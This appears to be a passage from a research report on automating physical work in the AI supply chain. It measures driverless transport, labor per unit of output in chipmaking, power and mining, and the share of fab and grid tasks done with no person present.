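Self-sufficient AI might not need cost parity either. A company can compare a robot's cost with a person's wages, but AI systems with no people left to hire could not. They could keep using robots that cost $100 per human-equivalent hour, as long as those robots could do the work and produce replacements faster than they wore out. Cotra asked a related question about whether engineers don't know how to build a good robotic hand or just can't do it profitably yet. If someone could build one for $100 million, the obstacle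 would be cost, which might fall with more production.

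## How much freight and passenger transport runs without a driver?

Driverless vehicles account for a very small share of traffic and are used far more for passengers than for freight. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gave about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but its cars drove about one in every 2,400 miles traveled in the state that quarter. That summer, two leading American developers of driverless trucks had about 60 trucks operating between them, some with a person still in the cab.

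Driving has the longest public record of any physical job that companies are trying to automate. Companies run self-driving vehicles on public roads, so they need permits, and regulators can demand data in return. California has published reports on self-driving tests since 2015, and its Public Utilities Commission now publishes robotaxi companies' trips, miles and calls for remote help every quarter.

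### What to count

*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes the latest of these data. The table illustrates the main measures with them. The last row assumes that Californians drive roughly 80 billion miles a quarter.

| Measure | Calculation | Waymo in California, third quarter of 2026 | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless trips | Trips with no driver or safety person aboard | 4.08 million | Short and long trips count equally |
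| Driverless miles | Miles with no driver or safety person aboard | 33.3 million | Includes miles with no passenger or cargo |
| Occupied share | Miles with a passenger, divided by all driverless miles | 52% | Falls when a company adds cars ahead of demand |
| Permitted area | Area where regulators allow the service | 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties | The company may serve only part of it |
| Vehicles per remote assistant | Vehicles in service, divided by assistants on duty | about 43 (all of Waymo, early 2026) | Hides peaks in demand and other support staff |
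| Share of all miles | Driverless miles, divided by all vehicle miles | about 0.04% | Can stay tiny while one city's taxis change quickly |

Companies also use the word "driverless" loosely. Some apply it to a vehicle with an observer aboard, as long as the observer doesn't drive.

### Robotaxis

Waymo's monthly ridership in California reached a record in September, 50 percent higher than a year earlier. But its ridership for the quarter was 3 percent lower than in the previous quarter. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, and ridership recovered after Waymo returned to them at the end of July.

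Waymo's miles rose 18 percent over the same quarter, but most of the extra miles were driven without a rider. The share of miles with no rider rose from 41 to 48 percent. Hubbard suggests that Waymo added cars faster than customers, or was preparing to serve new areas. Waymo gave fewer rides that quarter, though its mileage alone would have indicated strong growth.

The state approved an expansion that more than tripled the permitted area in the quarter, from 1,796 census tracts. Hubbard treats this as a sign of intent, since the state withholds where the rides took place.

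Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates that total at least 3,700 cars in 13 metropolitan areas, including over 1,200 in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles. Waymo's service areas cover about 3,900 square kilometers, not counting the newest cities. In October, Waymo announced that it was adding nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometers), according to Lambert's (2026) *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

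Waymo's California cars gave about 24 rides each per day in September. If its cars elsewhere were as busy, the national total would be about 2.7 million rides a month, or roughly 600,000 a week. The 4 million a month that Herger asks about in a headline therefore looks too high.

Tesla is far behind Waymo in driverless miles. Its robotaxis had driven over a million miles with no safety monitor in the car by September 3, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James's (2026) *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Waymo covers a million miles in California in less than three days. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* puts Waymo's lead at about 200 million miles.

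Tesla's fleet is also hard to track. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that by August the company's cars there appeared to be running without a supervisor inside. A month later, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* that only eight cars had been active in the city over seven days. Eight cars couldn't have driven the roughly 14,000 miles a day that Tesla's totals imply for August, so either the fleet was much larger then or most of the miles were driven in other cities.

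China's largest service, run by Baidu, may be close to Waymo's in size. Baidu reported 3.1 million rides with no driver or safety person in the third quarter of 2025, and a peak of 250,000 a week that October. Waymo's figures above are a year newer, so the two aren't directly comparable. Another Chinese company, Pony.ai, reported 1,159 robotaxis at the end of 2025, but this is a count of vehicles and doesn't show how many rides had no safety person.

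### Trucks

Aurora began hauling freight on Texas highways with empty cabs in May 2025. A couple of weeks later, Paccar, which made the trucks, asked it to put observers back in the cabs, according to TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Trucking Dive reported that Paccar was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora still counted the miles as driverless because the software was doing the driving.

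Most of Aurora's early driverless miles had a person aboard. The total passed 100,000 miles in the fall of 2025, with five trucks, and 250,000 in January 2026, according to Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026). *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) gives 440,000 as of June, an increase of about 38,000 miles a month since January. An American long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so the whole fleet drove about as much as four or five drivers would.

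To remove the observers, Aurora bought trucks from another manufacturer, International, and fitted them with newer hardware. In July it had 25 trucks in operation, only a handful of them from International. Aurora (2026) expects to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. Roush, which fits the equipment, was due to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October, which would produce about 250 in the last three months. Aurora could therefore meet its target, but only if Roush reached that rate on time.

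Kodiak AI has more experience running trucks with nobody inside, though on easier roads. It has done this since December 2024 for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico. By the end of September 2026, 37 customer trucks had done about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work, according to 中财网's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). That equals about 29 years of full-time work by one person, slightly less than Agility's Digit robots have logged. These driverless trucks travel at low speed, and Kodiak's highway trucks still carry safety drivers.

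Kodiak plans to start highway service without drivers by the end of the year, using five trucks for IKEA's supply company. The trucks will cover a 219-mile section of the road between Dallas and Houston, according to Wallace's (2026) *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. The service had not yet started on December 1, Fisher (2026) reported in *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight*.

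Kodiak AI (2026) publishes a measure of its readiness, which rose from 84 percent in February to 93 percent in August and 99 percent by November. It is the share of claims and evidence that is materially complete in the company's safety case, the written argument that its trucks are safe. The measure is a useful leading indicator of a launch date, but it tracks paperwork and testing, so 99 percent does not mean that the trucks handle 99 percent of situations.

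Other companies have published less. Bot Auto, a start-up in Houston, ran a truck between two local depots with nobody aboard in 2025. Chinese developers have concentrated on trucks that still carry a driver, convoys led by a staffed truck, and small driverless delivery vans. Companies such as Neolix have put thousands of these vans on city streets. The vans remove drivers from the last few miles of a delivery, but they can't carry a transformer or a load of steel to a building site.

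Driverless trucks carry a tiny share of American freight. American trucks move over 30 million tons of goods a day, according to Paxton. If Aurora's 200 trucks each carried two 20-ton loads a day, they would move 8,000 tons, or about 0.03 percent of the total.

### Mines

Driverless trucks have worked in mines since at least 2008, when Komatsu, a Japanese equipment maker, put them into commercial service at the Gabriela Mistral copper mine in Chile. The trucks follow mapped routes on private land, where the mine can keep people and other vehicles out of their way.

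About 2,000 driverless haul trucks were working at surface mines worldwide by 2024, according to the research firm GlobalData. That was probably a few percent of the world's tens of thousands of large mining trucks. Chinese coal mines have since added more. In May 2025 the power company Huaneng started running 100 driverless electric trucks at a single mine in Inner Mongolia.

Driverless vehicles contribute more to AI's supply chain in mine haulage than anywhere else in transport, because copper and other metals come from mines. Haulage is only one job at a mine, though, and people still maintain the trucks, repair the roads, and do much of the drilling and blasting.

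### Remote assistants

In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. Roughly half were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. When a car signals for help, they send it information or suggest a path, but the car drives itself. A separate team in the United States handles collisions and emergencies. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to about 10 miles an hour.

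Companies were less willing to tell Markey how often their vehicles needed help, but California's data now include that figure for Waymo. Its remote team helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. The rate was 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter, so the cars did not become more independent. They needed more help in total because they drove more, including when they were empty.

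Those stops averaged 73 an hour across the state. At the ratio Waymo gave Markey, about 49 assistants would have been on duty for the 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so each would have handled one or two stops an hour. Either the assistants spend much of their time on standby, or they do a lot of work the state doesn't count, such as advising cars that keep moving.

Standby staff matter when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights. Waymo's cars can cross such junctions without help, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm it is safe. Stalled cars blocked streets, and Waymo said afterward that a surge of these requests had caused delays.

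### The work that stays

Driverless vehicles still need people to do a driver's other jobs. Workers clean, charge and inspect robotaxis, replace worn tires and collect cars that break down. In Atlanta, Waymo has paid delivery couriers to close doors that passengers left open.

Trucks involve more of this work. A human trucker refuels, checks the tires and brakes, and stops at weigh stations for inspection. Aurora had only begun testing on-route fueling and weigh stations in May, with people supervising, according to its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Trucks also still need loading and unloading, as Lee pointed out. Kodiak's 219 driverless miles cover only part of the trip between IKEA's warehouse and its store, so human drivers will presumably drive the rest.

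No company publishes total labor per mile, but the remote part can be estimated. Waymo's cars in California average about 170 miles a day. If one assistant is on duty around the clock for every 43 cars, that is about three hours of remote work per 1,000 miles. A taxi driver averaging 20 miles an hour would need 50 hours to cover the same distance. Remote assistance would take about 6 percent as much labor as driving.

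Depot work could easily double that. If cleaning, charging and inspecting each car took half an hour a day, it would add another three hours per 1,000 miles. Engineers, mapping crews and customer service staff would add more, though their hours per mile should fall as the fleet grows.

How much labor a driverless truck saves depends on the distance. If a 219-mile run takes three hours and 40 minutes to drive, and people spend an hour at each end loading, unloading and inspecting, removing the driver cuts the trip's labor by about 65 percent. On a 50-mile run with the same work at each end, it cuts labor by less than 30 percent. Many of the AI production stack's loads, such as transformers and chip-making machines, are also awkward and need more handling than boxes of furniture.

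Driverless transport still fails Cotra's test of adequacy, which is to produce some output without any human help. If everyone vanished, Waymo's cars would keep driving only until they needed charging, repairs or remote help. They stop for remote help every 206 miles on average.

### From first ride to large scale

Google began its self-driving project, which became Waymo, in 2009. By 2017 it had cars on public roads near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, and in October 2020 it opened driverless rides there to the public. It passed 10,000 rides a week in 2023 and 100,000 in August 2024. Reaching 100,000 rides a week therefore took nearly seven years from the first cars with empty driver's seats, and just under four from the public opening.

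Most taxis still have drivers. Waymo's miles in California roughly doubled in the past year. If they kept doubling each year, they would make up half of all driving in the state in about ten years. If they grew 50 percent a year, as rides did in September, reaching half would take more than 17 years.

Lee thinks other robots will face similar delays. In his debate with Cotra, he said that Waymo's technology basically works, but that it will still take years to build the cars and win approval before most taxis are driverless. He also argued that the period before launch is hard to predict. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99 percent of cases correctly, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent. That improvement requires removing 99 of every 100 remaining errors, and the rarest cases are the hardest to find and practice on.

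Robots in the AI production stack will probably spread faster than driverless vehicles. A mistake on a public road can kill a stranger, while a robot in a fenced-off part of a chip plant is more likely to ruin some wafers. Factory owners also don't need a city's permission to add robots. Kodiak uses the same AI design in the oilfield and on the highway but needs a separate safety case for each, and its highway launch is coming about two years after its first driverless oilfield work. That gap gives a rough idea of how much the risks of public roads slow deployment.

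Cotra's main reason is that robots will become more general. A self-driving car can only drive, so 17 years of work on it produced one skill. She expects companies to train robots on a broad range of physical tasks at once, as they did with language models, which learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. If that works, each new job won't need a separate project like Waymo. Heavy demand for AI chips should also push chip companies to move faster than taxi companies have.

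Mines are the best evidence against a very short delay. They are private sites with few bystanders, and their owners pay high wages to drivers in remote places. Even so, 16 years after the first commercial service, only a few percent of large mining trucks were driverless. Kodiak's oilfield fleet, which also operates away from most of the public, had grown to only 37 trucks in its first 22 months. Slow approval can't fully explain either case. Mines keep expensive trucks for many years, and an owner has to rearrange the site around driverless ones.

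Humanoid robots also start from a weaker position than self-driving cars did. Waymo could fit its sensors and computers to cars that were already mass-produced, but makers of humanoids are still working on the body, especially the hands.

Waymo's seven years is therefore a reasonable guide for robots that work among the public, such as in homes or on streets. The delay should be shorter in chip plants and data centers, but Cotra's figure of no more than a couple of years would be faster than any driverless fleet described here has achieved. To match it, the AI industry's money and urgency would have to overcome obstacles that mining companies did not.

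## Is less human labor going into each chip, megawatt-hour and tonne of ore?

American power companies and coal mines more than halved their labor per unit of output in the late twentieth century, but neither has made a lasting reduction since 2006. Metal mines use more labor per unit than they did in 1987. Chipmaking takes far fewer hours of work per unit of computing power than it used to, but the largest contract chipmaker has more employees per wafer than it had ten years ago.

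### Hours divided by output

Direct labor is the hours worked inside an industry per unit of its output. Statisticians usually publish the inverse, output per hour, and call it labor productivity. American coal miners produced 5.22 short tons an hour in 2024 (a short ton is 907 kilograms), so each ton took 11.5 minutes of labor. Because the two measures are inverses, a 25 percent rise in productivity is a 20 percent fall in direct labor.

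The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has productivity estimates going back to 1987 for most of the relevant industries. The table converts the bureau's productivity growth rates into changes in direct labor per unit, so a minus sign means less labor. The power figures come from the August edition of the bureau's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), and the rest come from the June edition.

| US industry | Yearly change, 1987–2025 | Yearly change, 2019–2025 | Change in 2025 |
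|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other electronic components | −9.3% | −3.0% | −4.2% |
| Power generation and supply | −2.2% | +0.8% | −3.4% |
| Coal mining | −1.3% | −0.4% | −6.6% |
| Metal ore mining | +0.7% | +3.8% | +5.4% |
| Electrical equipment, including transformers | −0.8% | +3.0% | +5.6% |
| Industrial machinery, including chip-making machines | −0.5% | +3.8% | −1.5% |

In four of the six industries, each unit took more labor in 2025 than in 2019.

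The bureau counts the hours of everyone an industry employs, including managers, engineers and clerks. If a utility replaces half its billing department with software, direct labor per megawatt-hour falls even though just as many people repair the lines. As AI takes on more office work, this could cause large errors for anyone using these figures to track the physical-labor bottleneck.

### Chips

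American chipmakers produced 328 times as much per hour in 2022 as in 1987, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Manufacturing* (2025). Direct labor per unit therefore fell 99.7 percent. The industry's total hours fell only 9 percent over the same period, according to the bureau's *Hours Worked for Manufacturing* (2026), so nearly all of the decline in labor per unit came from higher output.

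The bureau mostly measures that output by adjusting the value of an industry's sales for price changes, not by counting chips. If a new chip does twice as much as last year's for the same money, a price index that adjusts for quality treats this as a halving of the price. Measured output then doubles, although the fab made the same number of chips with the same staff. Between 1987 and 2000, measured labor per unit of output halved about every two years, largely because transistors were shrinking, which let engineers double the number on a chip at roughly the same pace.

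Measured productivity can also change sharply for no physical reason. It fell 37 percent between 2011 and 2012 while hours rose 2 percent. American fabs did not lose a third of their production that year, so the most likely cause is a change in the source data or the price index.

Measuring output in wafers avoids relying on the price index. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced AI chips, reports its wafer shipments and headcount. TSMC's *Employees* gives a headcount of 43,591 at the end of 2014, and its *Human Capital* gives 46,968 at the end of 2016, which suggests about 45,300 in 2015. TSMC's *Letter to Shareholders* reports shipments of 8.76 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2015, so the company had about 5.2 employees per thousand wafers shipped that year.

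TSMC shipped 15.02 million wafers in 2025, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), and ended the year with more than 90,000 employees. That is 6.0 employees per thousand wafers, 16 percent more than the earlier figure. The year-end headcount exaggerates the increase because the company has been hiring, but even if TSMC averaged 85,000 employees over the year, the ratio would be up by about 10 percent.

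Labor per wafer can rise even as a fab becomes more automated, because wafers have become harder to make and TSMC's headcount includes researchers. In 2015, 48 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue came from chips of the 28-nanometer generation or finer. By 2025, 74 percent came from 7 nanometers or finer, which take more steps and more engineering. From the end of 2014 to the end of 2016, the number of technicians grew less than 2 percent, while the number of employees TSMC classes as professionals grew 12 percent. In its account of 2025, TSMC describes extending automatic wafer transport between fab areas, using AI to schedule machines, and introducing robots.

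Although computing power per hour of work better measures how quickly a given workforce can expand AI, wafers per hour of work is more useful for judging whether a fab could run without people. A fab that prints twice as many transistors on each wafer still needs someone to fix its pumps. Technician and maintenance hours per processing step, including those worked by equipment suppliers' staff, would be a better measure still, but chipmakers don't appear to publish this figure.

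### Electricity

Direct labor in American electric power fell 63 percent between 1987 and 2006, or 5.1 percent a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Utilities* (2026). By 2024 it had risen 16 percent from that low. A decline in 2025 reversed only part of that increase.

The bureau's output measure does not follow megawatt-hours exactly, because it weights kinds of sales differently. American plants generated roughly 4.1 billion megawatt-hours in 2006 and 4.3 billion in 2024, an increase of about 5 percent. Hours worked rose 8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Utilities* (2026). Labor per megawatt-hour has therefore been roughly level for almost two decades. The industry employed 420,600 people in 2025. If each worked 2,000 hours and the country generated about 4.4 billion megawatt-hours, each megawatt-hour took about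 11 minutes of direct labor.

Much of that labor depends on the size of the network, not on how much electricity it carries. A crew has to trim the trees along a power line however much power is flowing through it. Labor per megawatt-hour can therefore fall without any automation when demand grows, and it stops falling when demand stagnates. In 2025 the industry's output rose 4.9 percent and its hours rose 1.4 percent, so the measured saving of 3.4 percent came from selling more electricity, not from cutting hours. New data centers could produce several more years like that just by using more power.

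Labor figures for electric power also leave out the hours that outside firms spend building power plants, because those hours count toward the construction industry. If a solar farm takes 300,000 hours of labor to build and generates 200,000 megawatt-hours a year for 30 years, construction adds 3 minutes of labor per megawatt-hour. If five people then run it, working a total of 10,000 hours a year, operation adds another 3 minutes. The power industry's figures would include only the operating labor, so a country that replaced old coal plants with such farms would seem to have eliminated more labor than it had.

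Utilities also do some building with their own staff, which has the opposite effect. Their hours have risen 9 percent since 2021. If some of the added hours went into new lines and substations, the figures already include that work but not most of the electricity it will help deliver.

### Coal and metal ores

Coal has the longest data series, and because output is measured in tons, price indexes can't distort it. The National Mining Association's *U.S. Coal Mining Productivity Trends* (2025) reproduces government figures back to 1950, when a ton took 79 minutes of a miner's time. By 2000 it took less than 9 minutes. Labor per ton has risen since then, reaching 11.5 minutes in 2024, 34 percent above the low. It also rose 19 percent over ten years in the 1970s, then fell 72 percent over the next twenty.

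A small part of the recent rise in labor per ton of coal comes from a shift in output toward underground mines. Surface mines produce 8.94 tons per worker-hour and underground mines only 3.24, and surface output has fallen faster, according to the National Mining Association's *U.S. Coal Production Trends* (2025). If surface mines had kept their 2021 share of output, labor per ton would still have risen about 25 percent by 2024, instead of 29 percent, because both kinds of mine became less productive.

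Differences between individual mines could matter more. The Energy Information Administration's *Underground Coal Mining Productivity by State and Mining Method, 2024* gives 1.24 tons an hour for eastern Kentucky and 12.66 for Montana. If one very productive mine closes, the national average falls even if productivity at every other mine stays the same.

Tons per miner-hour also excludes contractors (National Mining Association 2024, footnote). In 2024, about 43,900 people worked at the mines by this narrow count, compared with 66,800 by a wider official count that includes contractors (National Mining Association 2025). The true labor per ton could therefore be about 50 percent higher than the measure implies. Including contractors changes the trend less. From 2017 to 2024, output per person in the wider count fell 18 percent, close to the 20 percent fall in tons per miner-hour.

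AI hardware needs copper and other metals more than it needs coal, but metal mining has done worse than coal mining at reducing labor per unit of output. At the rates in the table, American metal mines used about 30 percent more labor per unit of output in 2025 than in 1987. Most of that increase came after 2019, well after driverless haul trucks entered service at some of the world's mines.

Falling ore grades are a likely reason. If a copper mine's ore declines from 1 percent metal to 0.5 percent, the mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of copper. Even if better machinery cuts the labor per tonne of rock by 30 percent, the labor per tonne of copper rises by 40 percent. Someone who tracked only the rock would see rapid automation and miss this increase. Labor per tonne of copper is the more relevant measure here because AI needs the metal.

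### Outsourcing without automation

A hypothetical power plant generates 1 million megawatt-hours a year with 100 employees who each work 2,000 hours. That is 200,000 hours of direct labor, or 12 minutes per megawatt-hour. The owner then moves its 25 maintenance workers to an outside contractor, where they keep repairing the same turbines on the same schedule.

The plant's own payroll now covers 150,000 hours, or 9 minutes per megawatt-hour. Measured labor has fallen by 25 percent and productivity has risen by a third, although no jobs were lost. If plants across the industry made this change gradually over five years, direct labor would appear to fall 5.6 percent a year, slightly faster than in the power industry's best two decades.

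The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that purchased services, including contract labor, affect its productivity figures. Buying a service contract with each new fab machine has the same effect, as does having the manufacturer rebuild a mine's engines. Counting suppliers' hours would correct for this but would require data from many more companies.

### Has any series broken from its past?

Ordinary mechanization steadily reduces the direct labor needed per unit. Larger trucks, bigger turbines and better controls let the same crew handle more output, and each improvement removes a fraction of the remaining labor. If labor per megawatt-hour fell 5 percent a year and output stayed constant, the power industry's 420,600 workers would become about 205,000 after fourteen years, 32,000 after fifty and 2,500 after a century. The number would never reach zero, and if output also grew 5 percent a year,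 the workforce would hardly shrink.

One simple way to check for something new is to compare the latest yearly change in productivity with the average and usual scatter of earlier changes. In power, productivity fell by an average of 0.7 percent a year from 2007 to 2023, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. The 3.5 percent gain in 2025 was 1.5 standard deviations above that average, short of two, a common threshold for an unusual result. The gain also followed a 2 percent loss in 2024, leaving productivity about 1 percent above its 2023 level.

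Coal gives nearly the same result. Its labor productivity rose 7.1 percent in 2025, which was 1.4 standard deviations above the average for 2001 to 2023 but only brought the industry back to about its 2023 level. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Mining* (2026) shows larger gains in 2013, 2016 and 2021, and the 2021 gain disappeared within a year.

Metal ore mining now takes more labor per tonne. For chips, the evidence since 2023 is thin. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Output per Worker for Manufacturing* (2026) shows that chipmakers' output per worker fell 4 percent in 2023. Hours worked at chipmakers fell 3.9 percent in 2025, but they also fell during earlier slumps, by 16 percent in 2002 and 9 percent in 2009. For chips and other electronic components together, labor per unit fell 4.2 percent in 2025, less than half the average annual decline since 1987.

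These checks could miss a real break in manufacturing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not yet have full output data for 2024 and 2025, so it estimates output from industrial production figures, using historical relationships. If fabs had begun to operate in a new way, those relationships might no longer hold, and the change would show up only in later revisions. The bureau has also revised the power figures. *Revisions to Productivity and Costs for Detailed Industries* (2026) accompanied the August release, so joining its 2025 growth rate to the older yearly index is approximate.

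### What a new phase would look like

The threshold cannot be low, because the power industry's direct labor fell 8.9 percent a year between 1993 and 1998 without general-purpose robots. A fall of 10 percent a year for at least three years, measured in physical units and with contractors included, would be hard to attribute to ordinary mechanization. The same fall in several industries at once would be stronger evidence, since one industry can have a run of good years when weak mines close or demand surges.

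Hours worked should also fall while output grows. Output needs to keep growing because a shrinking industry can look more efficient by closing its worst plants. Coal mining and electronic components both met this condition in 2025, as many industries do in a single year, but power did not.

Marginal labor, the labor added with each extra unit of output, would probably fall sooner than average labor per unit. Old plants keep their staffing for decades, so changes in how companies build and run new ones affect the average slowly. Between 2015 and 2025, TSMC's annual output rose by about 6.3 million wafers and its workforce by 44,700, or 7.1 employees per thousand additional wafers, compared with an average of 5.2 in 2015. If TSMC could double its output again with hardly any new technicians or contractors, its marginal labor would be close to zero even though it still employed tens of thousands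 of people.

Even full automation at a few sites could go unnoticed in national figures. If plants producing one-twentieth of an industry's output began running without workers and the rest didn't change, direct labor would fall by 5 percent, the same as in an ordinary good year. Hours and output for each new plant would distinguish full automation from ordinary improvement, but companies rarely publish them.

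## What share of chip-plant and grid tasks is done with no person present?

No chipmaker or grid operator appears to publish this share. Scattered reports suggest that machines move and process most wafers with no person present, and that robots do a growing share of power grid inspections. People still do most of the maintenance and repair in both industries. Counting tasks can show this split, which isn't visible in average labor hours, but the result depends heavily on how the tasks are weighted.

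### Building a task share

The first step is to list a site's tasks and mark the ones that machines do unattended. Each task then needs a weight. The table shows one week at an invented chip plant. For tasks done by machines, it gives the hours a person would need to do the same work.

| Task | Times a week | Hours of work | Done by | Output stops within a week without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
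| Moving wafers | 12,000 | 200 | Machines | Yes |
| Inspecting pumps and pipes | 1,000 | 100 | Machines | No |
| Cleaning machines and replacing worn parts | 50 | 200 | People | Yes |
| Repairing failed machines | 10 | 80 | People | Yes |
| Changing chemical drums | 20 | 20 | People | Yes |

Machines do 99.4 percent of the plant's tasks with no person present when tasks are weighted by frequency, because machines do the short jobs that come up constantly. The share falls to 50 percent when tasks are weighted by hours, and to 25 percent when only the four tasks that stop output are counted, since machines do one of them.

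The last figure depends on how finely the list divides the work. Counting wafer transport as ten tasks, one per route, would raise it from 25 to 77 percent without changing anything in the plant. A list of the essential tasks that still need people is therefore more useful than the percentage.

"Unattended" also needs a definition. *太高效了！智能机器人8分钟完成电力作业* (Li, 2026) reports that in June a robot in Beijing connected a wire to a live power line in eight minutes. Workers handed it the wire, and assembling the robot takes two people five minutes, so assembly alone used ten minutes of human labor for an eight-minute job.

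In Xingan, a county in southern China, a two-armed robot rises to a power line in an insulated bucket, uses cameras to find the wire and tightens the fittings. A crew controls it from the ground, and the local power company has completed 177 such jobs, according to Science and Technology Daily (2026). Because the crew is on site, none of these jobs counts as done with no person present, even though a robot does the work on the line.

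This indicator should include two figures, the share of tasks done with nobody on site and the stricter share done with nobody involved, even remotely, because remote control can remove people from a site without making it any less dependent on them.

### Chip plants

The ratings below are rough judgments from the available reports and general knowledge of the two industries.

| Site | Task | Done with nobody on site? |
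|---|---|---|
| Chip plant | Wafer transport | Mostly |
| Chip plant | Process steps | Mostly |
| Chip plant | Chemical supply | Partly |
| Chip plant | Tool maintenance | Rarely |
| Chip plant | Fault recovery | Rarely |
| Power grid | Dispatch | Yes at power plants and lines, but with control-room staff |
| Power grid | Inspection | Partly |
| Power grid | Switching | Partly |
| Power grid | Line repair | Rarely |
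| Power grid | Storm recovery | Almost never |

Chip plants automated wafer handling first. In 2020, Applied Materials, a maker of chip equipment, published a five-level scale of automation. Automatic transport is level 1, and software that schedules machines and adjusts their settings between batches is level 2. Level 5 is full automation, which the company compares to a car with no steering wheel. People still maintain the equipment, supply parts and look after the building, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews (2026).

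Preventive maintenance, the routine cleaning, replacement and calibration that keeps machines from failing, is the largest gap in automation. More than 97 percent of component logistics don't suit robots, according to *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation* (Shim, 2026). Even a robot that could fit a new part would usually need a person to bring and unpack the part.

*Advancing Autonomous Fabs*, by Kim, reports a 2025 industry survey in which respondents expected full automation of this maintenance to take 8.23 years on average, or until about 2033. In the survey, 87.3 percent named equipment not designed for automation as a major obstacle. SEMI, the trade association behind the work, says the obstacle is a lack of common standards, not technology, but it writes standards and so has an interest in that diagnosis. Robots' trouble with loose cables suggests that technology is also an obstacle.

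Dextro, a robot arm from the equipment maker Lam Research, can clean etching chambers, remove stuck wafers and change bags of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats wafers, but a technician guides it, according to *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*. None of this work is therefore unattended by the strict definition. One arm serves many machines and moves to whichever is offline, because a plant couldn't justify the cost of one per machine, according to The Robot Report.

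Inspection robots are further along. In the service area below the production floor at GlobalFoundries' Singapore plant, two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots have made over 90,000 inspections since April, or roughly 200 per robot per day. They completed 99 percent of their missions, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). But inspection robots mainly give maintenance crews more time for repairs, according to a source quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*.

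Samsung says its AI system has cut the time to restore production after a fault to about a third. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) reports that the company presented this figure in March with a video of its plans, in which a mobile robot brings parts to a humanoid that inspects a faulty machine. Faster recovery doesn't show that a machine can recover without a person. Wccftech's *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union’s Leverage* (2026) reports that Samsung also shares live data with its equipment suppliers, so the suppliers' human experts can diagnose some faults remotely.

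Samsung has aimed for fully unmanned plants by 2030 since at least early 2024, when Tom's Hardware described the goal in *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*. Samsung now plans to choose robot suppliers this year, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots into its plants from 2028, according to ETNews. That schedule leaves about two years between the first robots and fully unmanned plants, so the 2030 date looks unlikely. The robots are expected to do preventive maintenance first, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*.

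Another Korean chipmaker, SK hynix, wants an "autonomous fab" by 2030 but hasn't said whether anyone would still work inside. Its head of digital transformation, Doh Seung-yong, told a conference in March that existing plants have to produce more because demand for AI chips is growing faster than the industry can build new ones (The Korea Times, 2026). This supports Cotra's prediction that AI demand would push chipmakers to automate. Lee had doubted that they would gain much from automating.

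Robot standards may give earlier warning than the companies' target dates, because rivals have little reason to agree on technical details unless they expect to buy many robots. Samsung, SK hynix and their American rival Micron are reportedly working on a shared charging standard for mobile robots (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). In May, a SEMI committee received a proposal for a *Guide for Maintenance Robot Communications* (2026).

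### Power grids

Dispatch means deciding which power plants run and how much they generate. Software does much of the calculation, and operators supervise it from control rooms. In Hangzhou, an AI dispatcher drafts plans for the city's grid, robot dogs patrol a cable tunnel 19 meters underground, and six-legged robots crawl inside substation equipment. Xinhua's *“AI员工”助力杭州电网迎峰度夏* (2026) reports that over 6,000 people still work at more than 1,500 sites a day during the summer peak. That is about one person for every 2.2 kilometers of the city's transmission lines.

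Robots have replaced over 80 percent of repetitive manual inspection at one power bureau in Guangzhou, according to company figures in the business newspaper Yicai (2026). That figure leaves out inspections that vary. Science and Technology Daily reported in November that a newer robot tests a string of 35 insulators on a 500-kilovolt line in six minutes, with accuracy above 95 percent and nobody climbing the tower. If that accuracy applies to each insulator, the robot could misjudge one or two per string.

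Switching, the opening and closing of circuits, often doesn't require anyone on site. Automatic relays cut off a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and control rooms can operate many switches remotely. Crews still have to operate older manual switches, and utilities don't appear to publish how often crews do this.

Repairs are much harder to automate. Yicai describes live-line work, complex maintenance and sudden faults as the dividing line for grid robots, because one wrong movement can injure someone or destroy equipment. Storms also break poles, knock down trees and block roads, often in hundreds of places at once.

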